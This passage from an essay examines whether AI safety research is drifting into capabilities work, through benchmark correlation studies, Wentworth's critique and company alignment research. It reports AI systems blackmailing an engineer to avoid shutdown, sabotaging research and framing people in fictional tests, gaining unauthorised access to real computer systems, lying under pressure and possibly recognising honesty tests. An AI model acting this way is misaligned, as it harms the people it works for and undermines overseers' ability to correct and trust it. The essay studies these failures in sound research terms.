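Neither closure ended safety research at OpenAI. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites OpenAI's report that people can learn less from the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model than from that of an earlier one. But the closures show how quickly priorities can change within a company. After its reorganisation, NIMH still protected the best behavioural applications through its percentile rule, whereas a company's alignment team has such protection only if the company chooses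 to provide it.

### When a safety score measures capability

Alignment researchers use machine learning because they study machine-learning systems, so their choice of tools is weak evidence that capabilities research is absorbing their field. A better sign would be that they had begun to measure success the way capabilities researchers do.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers compare models, rise simply because models become more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress in safety.

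They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that did well on one usually did well on the others. A statistical method called principal component analysis could therefore combine the twelve scores into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

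*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and *ρ* is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. The value ranges from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

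| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers like those people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
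| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The ethics results suggest this is partly because some benchmarks test knowledge, which grows with capability. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can identify what is right. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave, and more capable models generally did worse on both.

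Some of the correlation between capability and safety scores probably arises because the companies with the most capable models can also afford the most safety training. But Ren and colleagues also found correlations of 69.7 per cent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 per cent for MT-Bench in base models, which have not yet had chat training.

The choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose one model is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For these two models it comes to

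0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

and since lower is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across language models, the ranking by Brier score agreed with the ranking by accuracy at 95.5 per cent. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers present capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and that companies do it for public relations. Psychologists adapted their proposals to suit a richer funder, whereas AI safety, the smaller field, has enough money of its own to attract people from capabilities research. If Ren and colleagues are right, some of the money meant for safety pays for capabilities work, and counting safety grants or safety researchers would not reveal this.

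They also describe "scalable oversight" as a research question that changed in this way. The term originally meant finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check. Researchers increasingly used it for giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning and for improving its performance in mathematics. Two of the datasets used in this area, QuALITY and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), functioned as ordinary capability benchmarks. Researchers kept the term as the work changed, much as a psychology department can keep its name while hiring different kinds of researchers.

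### Later benchmarks

Researchers have since built tests that better separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, whether it states what it believes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. TruthfulQA could not have revealed this, since a model can score well on it just by knowing more.

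Newer models do not reliably behave better either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five of the newer models and more common in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and by 14.9 in the GPT family.

On some benchmarks, safety improves with capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models generally acted more safely. But open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, relied on unchecked assumptions and were easy to steer towards harm.

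The correlation between safety scores and general knowledge can depend on how researchers score even a single test. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that a model's general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with its accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, but only 0.16 with its accuracy on the safe records alone. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a program that labels every record unsafe would get 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

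Some of these correlations come from few models and may not hold when more are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and success on the safe records when they had tested nine models. With 20 models, it fell to the 0.16 reported above. An apparent conflict between two kinds of safety also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18. The same caution applies to the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, although a correlation above 80 per cent is less likely to be due to chance than a weak one.

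*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-2 to show why a safety score should not simply reward ability. GPT-5 might count as less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Researchers who accept this argument have not adopted the standards of capabilities research. The evidence on methods therefore suggests that parts of the field are confused, not that capabilities research has absorbed the whole field.

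### Wentworth and the streetlight

Alignment researchers might also drift to different questions without doing capabilities research. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says he thinks most of them work on easy problems rather than those that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the man in the old joke who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

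His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people have no reliable way to check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard but has no results, and she moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and produces a small but tangible result. Funders can see the result but cannot easily tell whether it will matter for more powerful systems, and they give him another grant. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on problems like Bob's, even though nobody decided that those were the important ones.

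Companies may select in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI before anyone else and consults two safety experts. One thinks alignment is too difficult to solve during a race, while the other's views just about allow for racing. The executive adopts the second expert's theory and continues the race. He may be sincere, but the company now employs people who find that theory plausible.

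Wentworth also blames individual researchers for avoiding hard problems, and student clubs for recruiting people without enough technical training. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. This is also a remedy for absorption by capabilities research, though he proposed it to counter a drift within alignment research.

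The selection argument does not depend on researchers being dishonest or stupid, and it resembles Shallice's explanation of why imaging teams published whatever their expensive scans produced. The rest of the essay is less well supported. Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, refers readers elsewhere for the argument, and admits that he is speculating about researchers' thinking. One reader who later reviewed the essay found much of it insightful but thought that researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity. Another said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme, and called much of what he criticised a sensible preference for tractable problems.

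Wentworth and his critics disagree about how much solving an easy problem helps with a hard one. Suppose solving the hard problem is worth 100 units and a research team has a 1 per cent chance of solving it. An easier problem is worth 5 units, and the team has a 40 per cent chance. The expected values are 1 and 2, so the team should take the easier one. Wentworth would say that the easier problem is worth close to 0, because methods that work on today's models will fail on systems that can deceive their testers. His critics think that today's models are early versions of those systems, and that working on today's models teaches researchers how to handle the later ones. No current experiment can settle this completely, but company research provides some evidence for each side.

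### What researchers inside the companies have found

Kutasov and colleagues studied a failure that other tests had found in models across the industry. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this too, and the researchers traced the problem largely to Claude's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat. By then, customers were also using Claude as an agent that could operate software on its own, and the good behaviour it had learned in chat did not fully carry over to that use.

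They tried to close the gap in several ways. The table shows the average rate of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
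| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| One twenty-eighth as much material, in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The model learned little from examples of correct behaviour alone and far more from examples that included good reasons. It learned most efficiently from conversations in which the person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, a situation quite unlike the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

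The study also shows that a safety score can mislead even if it is unrelated to capability. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

This is a strong example for the view that alignment researchers need machine-learning methods and company access. The failure appeared because capabilities work had changed what the models could do. To find the cause, the researchers needed the partly trained models and the training data, which outsiders do not have. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, so they did not need the largest one. Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5.

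Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out that Claude would do something catastrophic in an untested situation, and that other companies might not get the same results. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They also describe the alignment of superintelligent AI as unsolved, so Wentworth's objection could still hold.

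Events that summer supported their caution. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, so the incidents are not a fair measure of what customers receive. But they do show that low blackmail rates in fictional tests did not mean Anthropic had solved the wider problem.

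Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He first wrote the essay for colleagues at Anthropic and then published a version of it. If a company had fully taken over its alignment researchers' questions, they would have less reason to tell the public that the main question was still open.

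Some research questions have changed, however. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term project of breaking neural networks into understandable components to explain how they work. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems the team can tackle directly, with experiments to check its progress.

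The interpretability teams have good scientific reasons for the change, though Wentworth could reasonably call it streetlighting and a psychologist might recognise the pressure that NIMH put on basic research. DeepMind's researchers had found that a popular tool for breaking networks into components did poorly on practical tasks. Lindsey points out that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output could miss signs of trouble. His team also has actual misbehaviour to investigate, including attacks on real systems. By contrast, Shallice could find no good intellectual reason for psychologists to abandon cognitive theory.

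The new questions still concern alignment. Lindsey's team wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule, and how training will affect its behaviour later. He also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These statements complicate his own company's encouraging results and are unlikely to have been written to sell a product.

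### Products, patrons and automated researchers

Neuroscientists wanted to explain the mind, as cognitive psychologists did, so they had a use for good psychological theories even when they neglected them. Psychologists' inconvenient findings also never delayed the sale of a scanner. AI companies, however, sell what they build. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that rates Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate, reports that the company has filed the paperwork to offer shares to the public. Investors will want growth, and an alignment finding that delays a model costs the company money.

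Companies have a commercial reason to fund alignment research that stops assistants from ignoring instructions or deleting customers' files, because customers dislike both. They have less reason to study flattery, which some customers enjoy, or failures that may only appear in much more capable systems. Absorption is therefore most likely to be partial, with companies adopting the part of alignment that improves their products and the rest needing other funding. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about the company's alignment team, lists both the study of risks from future models and the development of an ideal persona for Claude, but only the persona work has paying customers.

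Alignment has two protections that basic behavioural research lacked. Some governments and foundations fund it for its own sake, and it has a practical aim that outsiders can understand. When a model breaks into a real computer system, the company has to explain what happened and needs people who can find out. Psychologists studying memory had no comparable emergency to justify their funding. Still, OpenAI's Superalignment team was disbanded despite having a clear aim and a public promise of resources.

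AI systems now also do part of the research, which could strengthen or weaken independent alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and tried to improve its score on several safety benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks.

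The best automated methods beat the human researchers' methods. They also held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. An experiment that takes thirty minutes on one processor costs little, so a university or a charity could run many without a large staff.

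But the agents worked only on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with harder tasks, including scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows, which was Alice's problem. In those areas, people may not notice when an automated researcher makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks can count common failures, but that the success of alignment research is enormously difficult to measure. If agents make measurable research far cheaper, Bob will produce results even faster than Alice, and funders may find it harder to justify supporting her.

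An outside group that relies on such agents may be renting them from a company whose models it wants to examine. Capabilities researchers can use the same agents and have more computing power to run them. So automation will probably make alignment research more productive while tying it more closely to the companies. It could reduce that dependence only if independent groups had good models of their own and enough computing power.

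### When absorption would be welcome

An alignment team that stayed independent but never influenced how anyone trained a model would have achieved little. If capabilities researchers took up its methods and treated good behaviour as part of making a good model, the two fields might merge with no loss. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by using the advice conversations in its production models. Neuroscientists did something similar when they adopted both the term "prediction error" and the psychological theory of learning it came from.

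*Safetywashing* suggests a way to decide which topics alignment researchers can give up. If a real safety property improves as models become more capable, companies will probably improve it anyway, and safety money would do more good elsewhere. A model's knowledge of common misconceptions is a likely example. Sycophancy and knowledge of biological weapons increased with capability, so researchers who care about safety have to keep working on these problems, wherever they are employed.

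This rule depends on measuring the right thing. R-Judge would be classified differently depending on which score is used, and a correlation across current models may not hold for future ones. The rule is least reliable for deception, because a more capable model might score better on an honesty test either by being more honest or by recognising the test. Someone has to be able to determine which it is and publish the finding without losing their job if the company dislikes it.
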